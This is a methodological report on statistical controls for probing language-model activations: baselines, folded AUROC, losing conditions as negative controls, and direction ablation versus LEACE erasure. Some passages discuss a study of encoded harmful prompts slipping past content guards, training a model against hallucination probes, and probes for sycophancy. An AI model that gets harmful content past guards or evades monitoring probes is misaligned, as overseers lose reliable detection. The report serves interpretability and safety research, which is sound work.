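When a probe's score drops from one condition to another, the change in the ceiling helps show whether the representation got worse. Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of simulated studies whose true effects differed by an amount hidden from the model. When the studies became noisier, a probe's R² for one of the quantities needed to weight them fell from 0.64 to 0.40. The ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, because the new data contained less information about the quantity, so no model could have represented it as well as before. The floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09. U, which measures where the score lies between the floor and the ceiling, went from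 0.78 to 0.82, so the lower R² does not indicate damage to the representation. A researcher who sees a low refitted score should check that the new inputs still determine the property.

Garg also computed text-only floors for four well-known language-model findings, with mixed results. One was that probes can read the coordinates of places from Llama-2. For places around the world, fragments of the name alone gave an R² of 0.61, and the published probes closed 63% to 77% of the gap between that floor and a perfect score. Within New York City, the floor was 0.33 and the published scores were 0.22 and 0.36. Those scores are no evidence that the model has a map of the city, since borough names and street numbers would be enough to produce them.

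A classifier trained on the conversation text predicted a user's age, gender, education or income group with 92% to 98% accuracy, and the published probes reached 94% to 98%. The conversations were role-plays written to reveal these attributes, so the similar accuracy on this dataset can't show whether the model represents them.

A better test uses examples on which the wording stops predicting the label. For statements comparing two numbers, a text classifier was 97% to 99% accurate at telling true from false, so a high probe score on them could reflect wording alone. When Garg trained the text classifier on those statements and tested it on Spanish–English translations, its accuracy fell to 49%. The published truth probes reached 97% with the same training and test statements, which wording can't easily explain.

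The ceiling is usually unknown for real language models. Garg set it to 1 for most of these comparisons, which can only make U smaller. Underestimating the floor is more dangerous because it makes the probe look better, and it is easy to do by accident.

Braun shows that a weak text baseline can cause false alarms. The aim was to detect whether a model had seen a benchmark's questions during training, by probing for a difference between those questions and similar unseen ones. An obvious measure is the probe's accuracy minus a text classifier's. On synthetic data with nothing to find, this measure (at its best layer) gave false alarms 3.0% of the time when the text classifier had 96 features, 53% with 400, and 98.8% with 1,200. The extra features lowered the text classifier's accuracy from 65.2% to 57.0%, because it had more weights to learn from the same examples, and this made the activations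 look better by comparison. A text baseline therefore needs as much tuning as the probe, and both small and large ones are worth trying.

Braun switched to comparing accuracy across layers, where the text score cancels out because it is the same at every layer. This comparison needed another baseline, which Braun estimated by splitting the unseen questions into two groups and probing for a difference between them. In tests on real models, this baseline varied 1.30 to 1.56 times as much from split to split as the shuffled-label null did. When Braun included this variation, the p-value of the paper's only significant result rose from 0.0075 to 0.0745. Any baseline estimated from data has its own error, and ignoring that error can make noise look significant.

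### Folding the AUROC

An AUROC (A) far below 0.5 is informative, as Jayabahu's 0.006 showed, but reporting the larger of A and 1 − A to account for such scores changes the null distribution. When there is nothing to find, A falls above and below 0.5 equally often, and taking the larger value moves every low score above 0.5. The average is then about 0.8 standard deviations above 0.5.

With m positive and n negative test examples, the standard deviation of a chance AUROC is √((m + n + 1) / (12mn)). This gives the following null values for max(A, 1 − A):

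| Test examples per class | Average by chance | Exceeded by chance 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| 75 | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| 500 | 0.51 | 0.54 |

An uninformative probe averages a folded score of 0.58 on 34 examples. On 150 examples, roughly the number of trials with a rival that Jayabahu used for testing, it would still score 0.58 or more about 9% of the time. Both figures assume independent examples and a single layer, and choosing the best layer as well would raise them.

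If a researcher suspects that a frozen probe's sign has flipped, she can choose the sign on one set of examples and score the probe on another, which keeps the null at 0.5. A refitted probe has already learned its sign from the tested condition, so a score below 0.5 on examples like those it trained on is probably due to noise or a fault in the split.

### From 0.472 to 0.528

A 2026 forum post is a good test of these ideas. Its author trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model to prefer answers that scored well on two probes, one for hallucinations and one for weak reasoning. Both original probes stayed flat over 200 training steps. The author also refitted a fresh probe at each of 11 checkpoints to separate hallucinated from correct answers, and its AUROC rose steadily from 0.472 to 0.528. The author concludes that the model had learned something in a direction the original probes could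 not detect.

The first and last scores are equally far from chance, one below and one above, so folding would make them identical. With 100 test examples of each class, a chance AUROC has a standard deviation of 0.041, and both scores would be within one standard deviation of 0.5. A score of 0.528 would fall outside the range that contains 95% of chance results only with more than 800 examples of each class. The refit could not detect the property at step 0, so there is no positive control to show that the procedure works on these labels.

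The smoothness of the rise adds less evidence than it seems. All 11 scores come from the same held-out examples, and neighbouring checkpoints have similar activations, so chance errors will carry over from one score to the next. The author also reports that the rise was 2.6 times as steep in the second half of training, but by the listed scores, the AUROC rose by 0.026 in the first 100 steps and 0.030 in the last 100, a nearly constant rate.

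The rise of 0.056 should be compared with the rises that shuffled labels produce. The author would shuffle the labels once, use that same shuffle at all 11 checkpoints to preserve the similarity between them, refit each probe, and record the change from first to last. Repeating this with a thousand different shuffles would show how often a rise that large happens by chance. If the real rise stood out, a second training run with randomly chosen preferences could test whether the two probes contributed to it. The author reports neither control, but lists as an open question whether 0.528 reflects "a meaningful capability gain or noise".

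## How do losing conditions serve as negative controls?

Claims based on probes usually compare a condition in which a property is easy to decode with one in which it is hard or impossible to decode. The second is the losing condition, this report's own term for a condition in which the claimed effect is weak or absent, or in which the model fails at its task. A researcher who refits the probe in every condition, using the same procedure, can use the losing condition to check both the claim and the refit.

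If refitting raises the losing condition's score to the winner's level, the original contrast came from the old probe, because new probes decode the property about equally well in both conditions. If the score stays low, and the same refitting procedure decodes another property from the same activations, the conditions differ in what a linear probe can decode. The low score is then also evidence that refitting doesn't find a signal in every set of activations.

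### Negative controls in epidemiology

Epidemiologists use negative controls to look for bias when they can't assign treatments at random. Older people who get a flu vaccine are hospitalised less often than those who don't. The vaccine may protect them, or healthier people may be more likely to get vaccinated. *Double Negative Control Inference in Test-Negative Design Studies of Vaccine Effectiveness* describes a study that also compared the two groups before the flu season, when there was no flu for the vaccine to prevent. The association between vaccination and hospitalisation was virtually the same as during the season, so most of it probably came from differences in health.

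The guidance paper *Negative controls and how to use them* recommends a framework that Marc Lipsitch and colleagues set out in 2010. A negative control should have no causal link to the variable of interest but should share its hidden sources of bias. The researcher should also state in advance the bias she expects and its direction.

Hospitalisations before the flu season are a good control because people's underlying health affects them as it does hospitalisations during the season. Similarly, a probe's losing condition should lack the property but share everything else that could give a refit a high score, such as wording that reveals the label. If the wording reveals the label only in the winning condition, the losing condition will score low even when the winning condition's score comes entirely from wording.

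The paper *Negative controls* warns that such controls can lack both specificity and sensitivity. A control can show an association because of a bias that doesn't affect the main comparison, and two opposing biases can cancel out and hide a real problem. For example, the wording in a losing condition might be revealing and raise the refitted probe's score, while noisier activations lower it, leaving an unremarkable 0.55.

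### An invented experiment with three outcomes

Suppose a researcher gives a model short stories in which Ann and Bob buy and sell apples, and asks who ends up with more. The model is nearly always right. When she pads the stories with twenty irrelevant sentences, it does no better than guessing. She claims that the model loses track of who has more. In support, she trains a probe on other short stories to read whether Ann has more, and its AUROC is 0.90 on the short stories and 0.55 on the long ones. (The experiment and all its numbers are invented.)

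The long stories are the losing condition. She refits the probe in both conditions with the same layer, penalty and number of training stories. As a positive control, she uses the same procedure on the long stories to decode who made the last trade, which the model can still report correctly.

| Outcome | Refit, short stories | Refit, long stories | Positive control, long stories |
|---|---|---|---|
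| (a) | 0.92 | 0.90 | Not needed |
| (b) | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.95 |
| (c) | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.57 |

In outcome (a), she has to give up her claim, provided the wording of the long stories doesn't give away the answer. The old probe did not fit the long stories, and the model's wrong answers need another explanation, such as a failure to use the information when it answers.

Outcome (a) also leaves her without a negative control, since both refits succeeded. She can get one by refitting the probe on activations from the end of each story's opening sentence, before any apples are traded. In this kind of language model, activations don't depend on later words, so these can't contain the result of the trades. If the refitted probe scores well above 0.5, either the opening sentences contain clues to the labels or she has made a mistake in the procedure.

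In outcome (b), her claim holds for linear decodability. The recipe that reached 0.92 on the short stories barely beats chance on the long ones, although the positive control shows that it can decode something from the same activations. The model could still encode the information nonlinearly or at another token.

The positive control should be about as hard to decode as the property in question. A probe could probably tell whether a story is about apples or money even with far too few examples to detect anything subtler. In the earlier toy network with 4,096 activations, doubling the noise would lower the best possible AUROC from 0.92 to 0.76, although the network would still encode the property in the same direction and at the same strength. A probe for a very strong signal would score close to 1 at either noise level, so its score would not show that the noise had increased.

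In outcome (c), she can't conclude anything about the long stories. The recipe missed a property that the model is known to retain, so it would probably have missed who has more as well. She may need more training stories, or a different layer or token. Outcomes (b) and (c) both have low frozen and refitted scores, so only the positive control distinguishes them.

A positive control can fail in only some arms of an experiment. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tests whether removing a direction from a model's activations harms the model's predictions of one concept more than its other predictions. As a positive control, the paper removes directions whose removal should have this effect, because they strongly influence the score of the concept's word. The test detected 79% and 100% of these directions at two layers of Pythia-160m, a very small language model, but only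 55% and 7% at two layers of the larger Pythia-410m.

At the layer with 7%, removing the direction harmed the concept less than it harmed everything else in 93% of cases, so the control did not produce the effect the test was meant to detect. The paper therefore relies on the control only for the smaller model. The losing condition needs its own positive control, even when the winning condition has one.

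### Testing the difference between the arms

Two arms don't necessarily differ just because one scores significantly above chance and the other doesn't. Suppose the refits had AUROCs of 0.62 and 0.58, each on 50 positive and 50 negative examples. The standard deviation of AUROC at chance is 0.058, so 0.62 is 2.1 standard deviations above chance and 0.58 is 1.4 above. At the usual 5% level, only the 0.62 is significant. But the difference between the arms is 0.04, with a standard error of about 0.08 if the two sets of examples are independent, so the data give no reason to think that the arms differ.

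Large samples cause the opposite problem. With 5,000 examples of each class, a score of 0.53 is more than five standard deviations above chance. If the other arm scored 0.92, both scores would be significant, and a researcher who tested only for significance would miss the large difference between them.

The relevant quantities are therefore the difference and its uncertainty. With 50 stories per class, the difference of 0.36 in outcome (b) is more than five times its standard error. The long stories are padded versions of the short ones, so the errors in the two arms are probably correlated. The researcher can account for this by repeatedly resampling the stories, keeping both versions of each story together, and recalculating the difference each time.

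Using a losing condition as a negative control assumes that the researcher chose it without looking at the scores. Suppose ten conditions all have a true AUROC of 0.70, and she tests each on 50 positive and 50 negative examples. The best and worst scores will differ by about 0.16 on average by chance. If she calls the worst condition the losing one and refits the probe using fresh examples, its score will probably return to about 0.70. The refit will seem to have fixed something, although nothing was wrong with the old probe. If she reuses the same test examples, some of the chance errors will carry over, and the false difference between conditions may remain after the refit.

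She can avoid both problems by choosing the losing condition without using the probe, for example by the model's accuracy on the task. Otherwise, she can choose it on one set of examples and do the comparison on another.

The arms may also differ in ways that affect the refit but are unrelated to the claim. AUROC doesn't depend on the class mix of the test set, but a probe trained on 20 true and 380 false statements learns less about true statements than one trained on 200 of each. Using equal numbers per class in every arm removes this difference. Length is harder to equalise in the story experiment because it defines the losing condition. The researcher could instead pad the stories with relevant sentences to test whether length alone lowers the score.

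### The same mistake with and without recovery

A losing condition can also supply one of the two classes that a new probe has to separate. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) used this design in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* with four models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They inserted a mistake such as 3 + 4 = 6 into the reasoning on school maths problems from the GSM8K dataset, then let the model continue. In the three DeepSeek-R1 models, the reasoning reached a wrong result but the final answer was still correct in 55% to 78% of cases. This happened in 20% of cases in Qwen3-4B, which more often corrected the mistake openly.

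To study this hidden recovery, Phan and colleagues averaged the activations over the tokens of the final answer. They then trained a linear probe to distinguish between ordinary runs with correct reasoning and runs that had recovered from an inserted mistake. The probe's AUROC on GSM8K was between 0.998 and 1.000 at each model's best layer. But only the recovered runs had a mistake in their reasoning, so the probe could have been detecting the mistake, or its effect on the later text, instead of the recovery.

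Runs that had the same kind of mistake but ended in a wrong answer are the natural losing condition. Phan and colleagues first applied the frozen probe to these runs. It classified 64% to 68% of them as recovered, compared with at least 98.6% of the runs that did recover. The researchers consider the lower figures close to the 50% expected of a random classifier and conclude that the probe doesn't merely detect corrupted reasoning.

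The rate for unrecovered runs should be compared with the rate for ordinary runs, not with 50%. The probe separated recovered runs from ordinary ones almost perfectly, and its probabilities were well calibrated, so it must have classified very few ordinary runs as recovered. If it responded only to recovery, it should have classified very few unrecovered runs that way too. It classified about two-thirds of them as recovered, which suggests that much of its signal came from the inserted mistake. The gap between two-thirds and 98.6% supports the narrower conclusion that something else also contributed.

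Phan and colleagues' other control is more convincing. They trained a new probe to separate recovered from unrecovered runs. Every run now contained an inserted mistake, so the probe could not separate them by detecting whether one was present. The AUROC was 0.886 to 0.991 on new GSM8K problems and 0.856 to 0.956 on MATH-500, a harder set that the probe had not trained on. They used layers they had selected for a different experiment, rather than choosing them based on these scores. They also weighted the classes equally in training because one was more common.

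This design holds the presence of a mistake constant, but not the difficulty of the problem. Models probably recover more often on easy problems, so the probe may partly detect how easy a problem is. The final answers also differ. In the paper's main example of recovery, the model recalculates 3 + 4 as 7 in its answer, contradicting its earlier reasoning, whereas an unrecovered answer may repeat the wrong result. The activations come from the tokens of these answers, so a classifier trained on the text of the reasoning and answer would be a useful baseline.

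The losing condition may also contain the error detection it should lack. In an unrecovered run, a model could detect the mistake and still fail to find the right answer. The probe would then be separating successful corrections from unsuccessful ones. The high AUROC is good evidence that activations differ between runs that recover and runs that don't, but weaker evidence for Phan and colleagues' interpretation that this difference reflects an ability to notice errors.

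### Using losing conditions to set a floor

With many losing conditions, a researcher can estimate how high a probe scores when there is nothing for it to detect. *Unread or Unenforced?* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) did this with two content guards, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, which are models that classify prompts as safe or unsafe. If an encoded harmful prompt gets past a guard, the guard may have failed to read it, or may have read it and still classified it as safe. The researchers trained a probe on 100 harmful prompts and 100 harmless ones on matching topics, all in plain text, then applied the frozen probe to the same prompts under 19 encodings.

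Zhang and colleagues did not refit the probe on the encoded prompts. They argue that this would be circular, because a new probe could succeed by using any difference that survives the encoding, even if the guard had not understood the content. Length is one such difference. The harmful prompts averaged 86.0 characters and the harmless ones 73.8, and length alone separates them with an AUROC of 0.654. The plain-text prompts had the same imbalance, so the frozen probe could use length too and also needed controls.

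The losing conditions were encodings that the guard's base model, the general model its developers built it on, could not decode. When the researchers asked for the decoded text, one base model failed on every prompt for 12 of the 19 encodings, and the other for 14. If the guards are equally unable to decode these, the probe should find no content to read. The researchers chose the losing conditions using only the base models' output, so the probe's scores could not influence the choice.

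The table shows how many encodings passed as the researchers added tests, and how many of those the base model could not decode.

| Tests applied | Llama Guard 3: passed | Undecodable | WildGuard: passed | Undecodable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | 17 | At least 10 | 12 | At least 7 |
| Labels shuffled among prompts of similar length | 6 | 1 | 7 | 3 |
| Floor from losing conditions added | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
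| Separate prompts for training and testing added | 3 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

In a conventional shuffling test, 17 encodings passed for one guard and 12 for the other, although the base models could decode only 7 and 5. If the guards share their base models' limits, most of these passes must be false positives. Shuffling labels only among prompts of similar length removed many of these passes. Zhang and colleagues set the floor at two standard deviations above the average AUROC of the undecodable encodings. Four encodings per guard scored above it.

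In Zhang and colleagues' first analysis, the most striking result came from a probe suggesting that Llama Guard had understood 77% of the harmful prompts under one encoding without blocking them. The probe scored higher than all 200 length-matched shuffles, but the base model could not decode any prompts in that encoding. The probe was therefore almost certainly reading some surface feature, and the result did not hold. The researchers found three similar cases on WildGuard, with apparent rates of 66% to 76%. In all four cases, the guard had blocked none of the prompts.

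The zeros in the table are partly guaranteed, because the undecodable encodings both define what counts as a false positive and set the floor they would have to exceed. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this. On one guard, an undecodable encoding would have scored above the floor, but their software had already classified it as a control, so it could not pass. A more informative test would leave out one losing condition at a time, calculate the floor from the others, and count how often the omitted condition exceeds it.

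The floor also did not reveal a bias that the losing conditions did not share. The researchers had trained the probe on plain-text versions of the same prompts, so it could recognise them. When they trained it on half the prompts and tested it on the other half, the highest AUROC fell from 0.985 to 0.845.

For seven combinations of guard and encoding, recognition of this kind added between 0.147 and 0.238 to the AUROC. For the undecodable encodings it added at most 0.048, presumably because a guard can't recognise a prompt it can't decode. The correction therefore lowered the floor by only 0.003 on one guard and 0.020 on the other, while scores for the encodings that had passed fell by 0.04 to 0.20. This is why epidemiologists require a negative control to share the bias it is supposed to reveal.

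After the correction, one more encoding failed for Llama Guard, with an AUROC of 0.706 against a floor of 0.707. Its score ranged from 0.63 to 0.79 depending on the split, so it could easily have passed on a different one. Zhang and colleagues call every failed encoding "unmeasured", including this one, because a low score does not show that the guard failed to read the prompt. A positive control within those encodings could help settle some cases.

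### When a low score counts as a result

Sion (2026) repeatedly had to deal with low scores in *Before the Choice*, a study of whether a language model represents the options it doesn't choose. Google's open model Gemma-4-31B read the rules of a small maze-like graph and chose between two first moves, A and B. Sion trained probes on the activations just before the answer to identify states along the path the model did not choose.

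The first probe failed a test that Sion had preregistered. It had to identify a state correctly in both graphs of a related pair, and it succeeded for 2.0% of 293 pairs. A baseline that used seven features of the text and the model's choice succeeded for 19.5%. A later check showed that the same kind of probe could not identify even states on the chosen path that appeared explicitly in the prompt. The probe could not do the task, so its failure was little evidence that Gemma ignores the path not taken.

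Sion then built a better test, in which the path not chosen now split into one branch that led to a reward and one that led to a dead end. Each graph had a twin with the two branches swapped and the same best first move. Sion used a new type of probe to identify the rewarded branch, with a chance level of 0.5.

It scored 0.479, with a p-value of 0.75. Sion had also set a positive control, in which the probe had to pick a simple state on the chosen path from twelve candidates with an accuracy of at least 0.80. The probe reached only 0.399. This was nearly five times the chance rate of 0.083, so it was detecting something, but Sion kept to the threshold and ruled the 0.479 inconclusive. This would be outcome (c) in the story experiment.

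The choice of layer was part of the problem. Sion had picked layer 56 by its scores on the main question, but those scores were all near chance, so the choice was more or less arbitrary. At layer 40 the positive control reached 0.752, still below the threshold. The probe also needed more data, since accuracy on the control rose from 0.394 to 0.621 to 0.752 as the number of training graphs grew from about 218 to 421 to 852.

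For the next run, Sion added 3,000 graphs and chose the layer by its score on the positive control, measured on graphs used nowhere else in the analysis. The control now scored 0.886 on new graphs. A second positive control, predicting which branch of the chosen path continued to the reward, scored 0.756. The score for the path not chosen was 0.521, with a 95% interval from 0.480 to 0.557.

This low score is much more informative than the 0.479 because the probe had already read comparable things successfully. A small effect is still possible, since the interval is hard to reconcile with an accuracy of 0.60 but not with 0.54. Sion decided not to run a further test on about 600 groups of related graphs, having estimated that it would have only a 35% chance of detecting a true advantage of 0.02.

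The twin graphs also needed a different calculation of chance. The correct branch always switches between twins, so a probe that always switches its answer too, but is otherwise random, gets both twins right half the time. Sion had planned to count a pair as a success if the probe was right on both twins, and had assumed a chance rate of 25%. In simulations of such a probe, this test gave a false alarm every time. Before collecting the data, Sion replaced it with a test based on accuracy per graph, averaged within each group of related graphs. The new test's false alarm rate in the same kind of simulation was 2.2%, against a target of 2.5%.

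The scores of 0.756 for the chosen path and 0.521 for the other suggest that Gemma mainly represents the path it is going to take. But the scores come from different selections of graphs, so subtracting one from the other would not be a fair test. Sion found 25 groups of graphs that allowed a closer comparison, and in these the chosen path scored 0.26 higher, with an interval from 0.12 to 0.40. This comparison tests the difference directly, but Sion devised it after seeing the other results and ran it on a small subset. Sion therefore treats the contrast as a hypothesis for a new study, which would need fresh graphs and the same positive controls on both paths.

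## Does removing a probe's direction remove the information?

To test whether a model uses the information a probe detects, researchers usually ablate the probe's direction, meaning they remove it from the activations while the model runs, and measure how well the model does its task. They conclude that the model needed the information if accuracy falls, and that it didn't if accuracy stays about the same. Both conclusions assume that the ablation removed the information, which researchers can check by refitting the probe on the ablated activations.

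### Removing one direction

Ablating a single direction replaces each activation vector h with

h′ = h − (h · ŵ)ŵ

where ŵ is the probe's weight vector w divided by its own length. The term h · ŵ measures how far h extends along the probe's direction, and the formula subtracts exactly that much. For h = (2, 1) and w = (1, −0.5), the result is h′ = (0.8, 1.6). The weighted sum is now 0.8 − 0.8 = 0, and it will be 0 for every other input too. The old probe gives every input the same score, b, and can't tell any two apart.

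A different linear probe may still be able to read the property after the ablation, because removing one direction from a layer with 4,096 activations leaves the other 4,095 dimensions unchanged.

Jiang tested this on small models trained on three tasks that require tracking a state through a sequence. In the Parity task, the model reads 0s and 1s and outputs at each position whether the number of 1s so far is odd. In the S3 task, it reads a series of instructions for rearranging three objects and outputs which of the six possible orders they are in. In Dyck-2, it reads two kinds of bracket and outputs how deeply they are nested. The five architectures were a transformer and four that carry a running memory from one token to the next (Mamba, Mamba-2, LSTM and GRU). Four random seeds for each combination of task and architecture gave 60 models, each with four layers and 128 activations per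 layer.

Probes refitted after the ablation recovered almost all of the original accuracy. For the transformer on Dyck-2, first-layer accuracy was 1.000 both before the ablation and after refitting. For Mamba on Parity, last-layer accuracy went from 0.987 to 0.988. In 58 of the 60 models, the refitted score was within 0.02 of the original, and only one of the other two fell substantially. A probe for more than two classes uses several directions, and a new probe still succeeded after all of them were removed.

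On Dyck-2, removing the probe's direction reduced the models' task accuracy by close to a third, although a new probe could still decode the nesting depth perfectly.

Jiang explains how this can happen with two activations, h = (y, y), that both carry the same property. If the probe reads the first one, ablation turns h into (0, y), so the old probe fails, but a refitted probe can read y from the second activation without any loss. Task accuracy collapses if the model's later layers also read the first activation, and doesn't change if they read the second. Since y is still present in both cases, the change in accuracy depends on which copy the model reads and doesn't show whether the model needs y.

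### Removing directions until the probe fails

If one direction isn't enough, a researcher can keep going. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced a procedure called iterative nullspace projection (INLP):

1. Train a linear probe on the activations.
2. Remove its direction from every activation vector.
3. Train a new probe on what remains.
4. Repeat until a new probe does no better than guessing the most common class.

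The nullspace in the name is the set of vectors for which the probe's weighted sum is 0. Every round refits the probe, which shows whether a probe can still recover the information after the earlier rounds.

*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) used INLP to test which grammatical information BERT, an early language model, uses to predict words. The study removed grammatical properties from BERT's last layer and measured the change in word-prediction accuracy. A linear probe could identify parts of speech with 92.3% accuracy, and removing them lowered word-prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%. A probe could also identify where phrases began with 85.1% accuracy, compared with 59.3% for guessing, but removing that information left word-prediction accuracy at 94.2%. BERT's output evidently didn't depend on that information at that layer.

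Removing many dimensions from a layer damages it regardless of what they encode, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions. For parts of speech, INLP had removed 264 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and removing 264 random ones lowered word prediction accuracy only to 89.7%. For dependency labels, which describe how each word relates grammatically to another, INLP removed 738 dimensions. Accuracy fell to 7.1%, but removing 738 random directions also lowered it to 12.3%. Elazar and colleagues count dependency labels among the properties that matter for word prediction, but the five-point gap is weak evidence for that because both removals nearly destroyed the layer.

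Another control was to give the removed labels back to the model and retrain its output stage. This fully restored word-prediction accuracy for parts of speech but only raised it to 73.8% for dependency labels, so INLP must have removed other useful information along with the dependency labels.

Jiang applied INLP to the 60 small models and to two larger ones, Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, after fine-tuning them on the same tasks. Chance accuracy differs between tasks, so Jiang reports the relative drop:

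(clean − ablated) / (clean − chance)

A model that falls from 0.99 to 0.55 on Parity, where chance is 0.5, has a relative drop of 0.44 / 0.49, or 0.90. The table shows the averages for Parity.

| Model | Directions removed | Refitted accuracy afterwards | Relative drop | Relative drop, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 96 of 128 | 0.656 | 0.945 | 0.001 |
| Mamba | 72 of 128 | 0.512 | 0.464 | 0.000 |
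| Mamba-2 | 66 of 128 | 0.517 | 0.972 | 0.000 |
| LSTM | 100 of 128 | 0.859 | 0.965 | 0.000 |
| GRU | 100 of 128 | 0.646 | 0.779 | 0.024 |
| Pythia-160M | 140 of 768 | 0.538 | 0.713 | 0.024 |
| Mamba-130M | 255 of 768 | 0.635 | 0.886 | 0.013 |

In the small models, removing a single direction lowered performance by 0 to 4.9% on Parity and S3. Removing the larger subspace lowered it by 0.78 to 0.98 in nine of the ten combinations of task and architecture, while removing random subspaces of equal size lowered it by at most 0.039. A researcher who removed only single directions would have concluded that these models hardly use the state they track.

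The contrast may be smaller for some models. Jiang's appendix also lists single-direction drops of 19% for Mamba and 32% for the transformer on Parity, with no explanation of why they differ from the main text's figures. The refitting result doesn't depend on which set of figures is right.

A bigger problem is that most of the erasures were incomplete. Jiang stopped INLP after 100 directions in the small models. With the LSTM on Parity, a new probe was still 85.9% accurate at that point, even though the model had lost nearly all of its ability to do the task. By Jiang's own standard, this result doesn't test whether the model needs the information. The model seems to have used a copy that INLP removed, while the new probe found a copy that remained, as in the (y, y) example.

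The best evidence comes from Mamba-2. Refitted probes fell to about chance in every run on Parity and S3, and the models lost 0.97 and 0.98. In the pretrained models, refitted probes reached chance before the limit of 256 directions in only 4 of 16 runs.

By contrast, in one run with a Mamba model on Parity, removing only 23 directions with INLP brought a new probe down to 0.514 and left the model's accuracy unchanged. The model could apparently do the task without linearly decodable parity at that layer. This was its last layer, so little computation remained that could have rebuilt parity from a nonlinear code. Jiang doesn't propose a mechanism, and a nonlinear probe on the erased activations would have been a useful next step.

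Dyck-2 is harder to interpret because INLP always hit its limit, and removing 100 random directions out of 128 caused drops of 0.31 to 0.64. The comparison is fairer at 32 directions, where the transformer lost 0.83, compared with 0.04 for random directions, but the LSTM lost 0.57, compared with 0.28 for random directions.

The results also vary widely between seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.40 for Mamba on Parity and 0.35 for Pythia-160M. They are good evidence that single-direction ablation can mislead, but they can't show how often it does so in large language models, because the experiments used four seeds each and tested small models on artificial tasks.

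### What a drop from one direction does show

Jiang correctly argues that neither a large drop nor a near-zero one shows whether the model needs the information. But a large drop does mean that the model must be using something along the probe's direction, because Jiang also removed random directions along which the activations varied about as much, and this never caused a drop of more than 0.004. Knowing this may be enough for someone who wants to find which part of the activations drives a behaviour.

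The model may use the probe's direction for a property other than the one the probe was trained on, since several properties can share a direction. The formula also sets the activations to 0 along ŵ, rather than to their average. If that average is far from 0, the model's later layers receive activations unlike any they had in training. Jiang's random directions don't control for this, because they matched the probe's direction in variance but not in average.

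A near-zero drop can result from how the probe was fitted. Researchers often rescale the activations to equal variance before fitting a probe, then divide each weight by that activation's standard deviation to return to the original scale. This gives large weights to activations that hardly vary. In the pretrained Mamba on Parity, the resulting direction carried no more variance than a random one, so removing it barely changed the activations, and the drop was 0.02%. When Jiang removed the larger subspace from the same model, the drop was 0.89.

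The effect of ablation also depends on the layer. On Dyck-2, several neighbouring layers tie for the best probe accuracy at 1.000. In two of the small Mamba models, the selected layer happened to be layer 2, where ablation reduced performance by 12% to 14%. In the other two, it was layer 3, where ablation did not reduce performance. In Mamba-130M, the probe was most accurate at the last layer, where ablation reduced performance by 0.7%, while ablation four layers earlier reduced it by 46%.

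A 2026 forum post proposes single-direction removal as a standard check for safety probes. The post argues that a probe may not control a behaviour even if it detects the behaviour and its direction can be used to steer it. The check therefore requires that removing the direction makes the behaviour less frequent, and the post tests this for refusal and sycophancy in several models.

If removing the direction lowers the rate, the refit objection barely weakens the author's claim, because the model was using something along that direction. This isn't a test of necessity, though, since another copy of the information may remain. If the rate doesn't fall, the proposed protocol is to report that no linear direction at that layer can suppress the behaviour, but removing one or two directions can't establish that. Jiang's Parity models also showed almost no effect when one direction was removed,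 then failed when more were removed.

### One well-chosen direction can be enough

In the (y, y) example, removing the first activation leaves y in the second. Removing the direction (1, 1) instead, which is also a single direction, turns (y, y) into (0, 0), and no probe can then recover y.

An ordinary probe may not find (1, 1), because probes give more weight to activations with less noise. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 in the first activation and 1 in the second. The best linear probe then has weights proportional to (4, 1). A refitted probe can achieve the following AUROCs after each ablation:

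| Direction removed | Best refitted AUROC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.999 |
| (1, 0), the first activation | 0.92 |
| (4, 1), the best probe | 0.85 |
| (1, 1), the difference between the class averages | 0.5 |

True statements average (1, 1) and false ones (−1, −1), so removing the direction of the difference between the two averages erases y. *LEACE* (2023) proves the general rule that no linear probe can do better than a constant guess, under any convex loss, if and only if every class has the same average activation. This is equivalent to zero covariance between each activation and the label.

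If all the classes have the same average activation, a linear probe can't achieve a lower convex loss than it would by giving every example the same score. The probe's average score over a class is its score at the class average, so every class has the same average score. Because the loss is convex, its average over each class can't be lower than the loss at that shared score.

For two classes, there is only one difference between averages, so one direction is enough. The paper's method, also called LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), removes it while changing the activations as little as possible. For two classes, its formula reduces to

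r(h) = h − [w · (h − μ) / (w · d)] d

where μ is the average activation, d is the difference between the class averages, and w is d multiplied by the inverse of the activations' covariance matrix. In the example, w points along (4, 1) and d along (1, 1). LEACE uses the best probe to measure how much of the property is present, then subtracts it along the difference between the averages. For h = (1.5, 1), it subtracts 1.4 from both activations and leaves (0.1, −0.4), which depends only on the noise.

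INLP removes the probe's own direction, so it needs many rounds. In the example, one round would still leave an AUROC of 0.85, and a second would delete everything, including any unrelated information. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that removing the difference between averages a single time hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP. On BERT, 20 rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions and still left parts of speech decodable, whereas LEACE removed 17 dimensions.

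The number of INLP rounds is therefore weak evidence of how many dimensions a property occupies. Ravfogel and colleagues concluded that gender in word vectors spans dozens to hundreds of directions, but INLP would also need many rounds if its probes kept missing the one direction that mattered. The claim in Jiang's title that single-direction ablation is not a necessity test holds for the directions of ordinary probes but is too broad. Parity has two classes, so LEACE could have made it linearly undecodable by removing one direction, even in the pretrained models where INLP ran out of rounds.

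This also affects the forum post, whose author took some directions from differences between class averages. Removing one of these directions from Gemma-2 raised refusals by 3 percentage points instead of reducing them. A surviving linear copy at the same layer and token probably doesn't explain this, unless the averages were different on new prompts. The model could have used a copy at another layer or token. The ablation could also have made harmful and harmless prompts look alike by making both look harmful, in which case the model would keep refusing.

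LEACE guarantees equal averages only on the examples used to compute them. He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that a probe fitted to those same examples will have an AUROC of exactly 0.5 by construction, so that score is not evidence that the erasure works on new data. A proper check needs one set of examples to fit the eraser, another to refit the probe and a third to score the probe.

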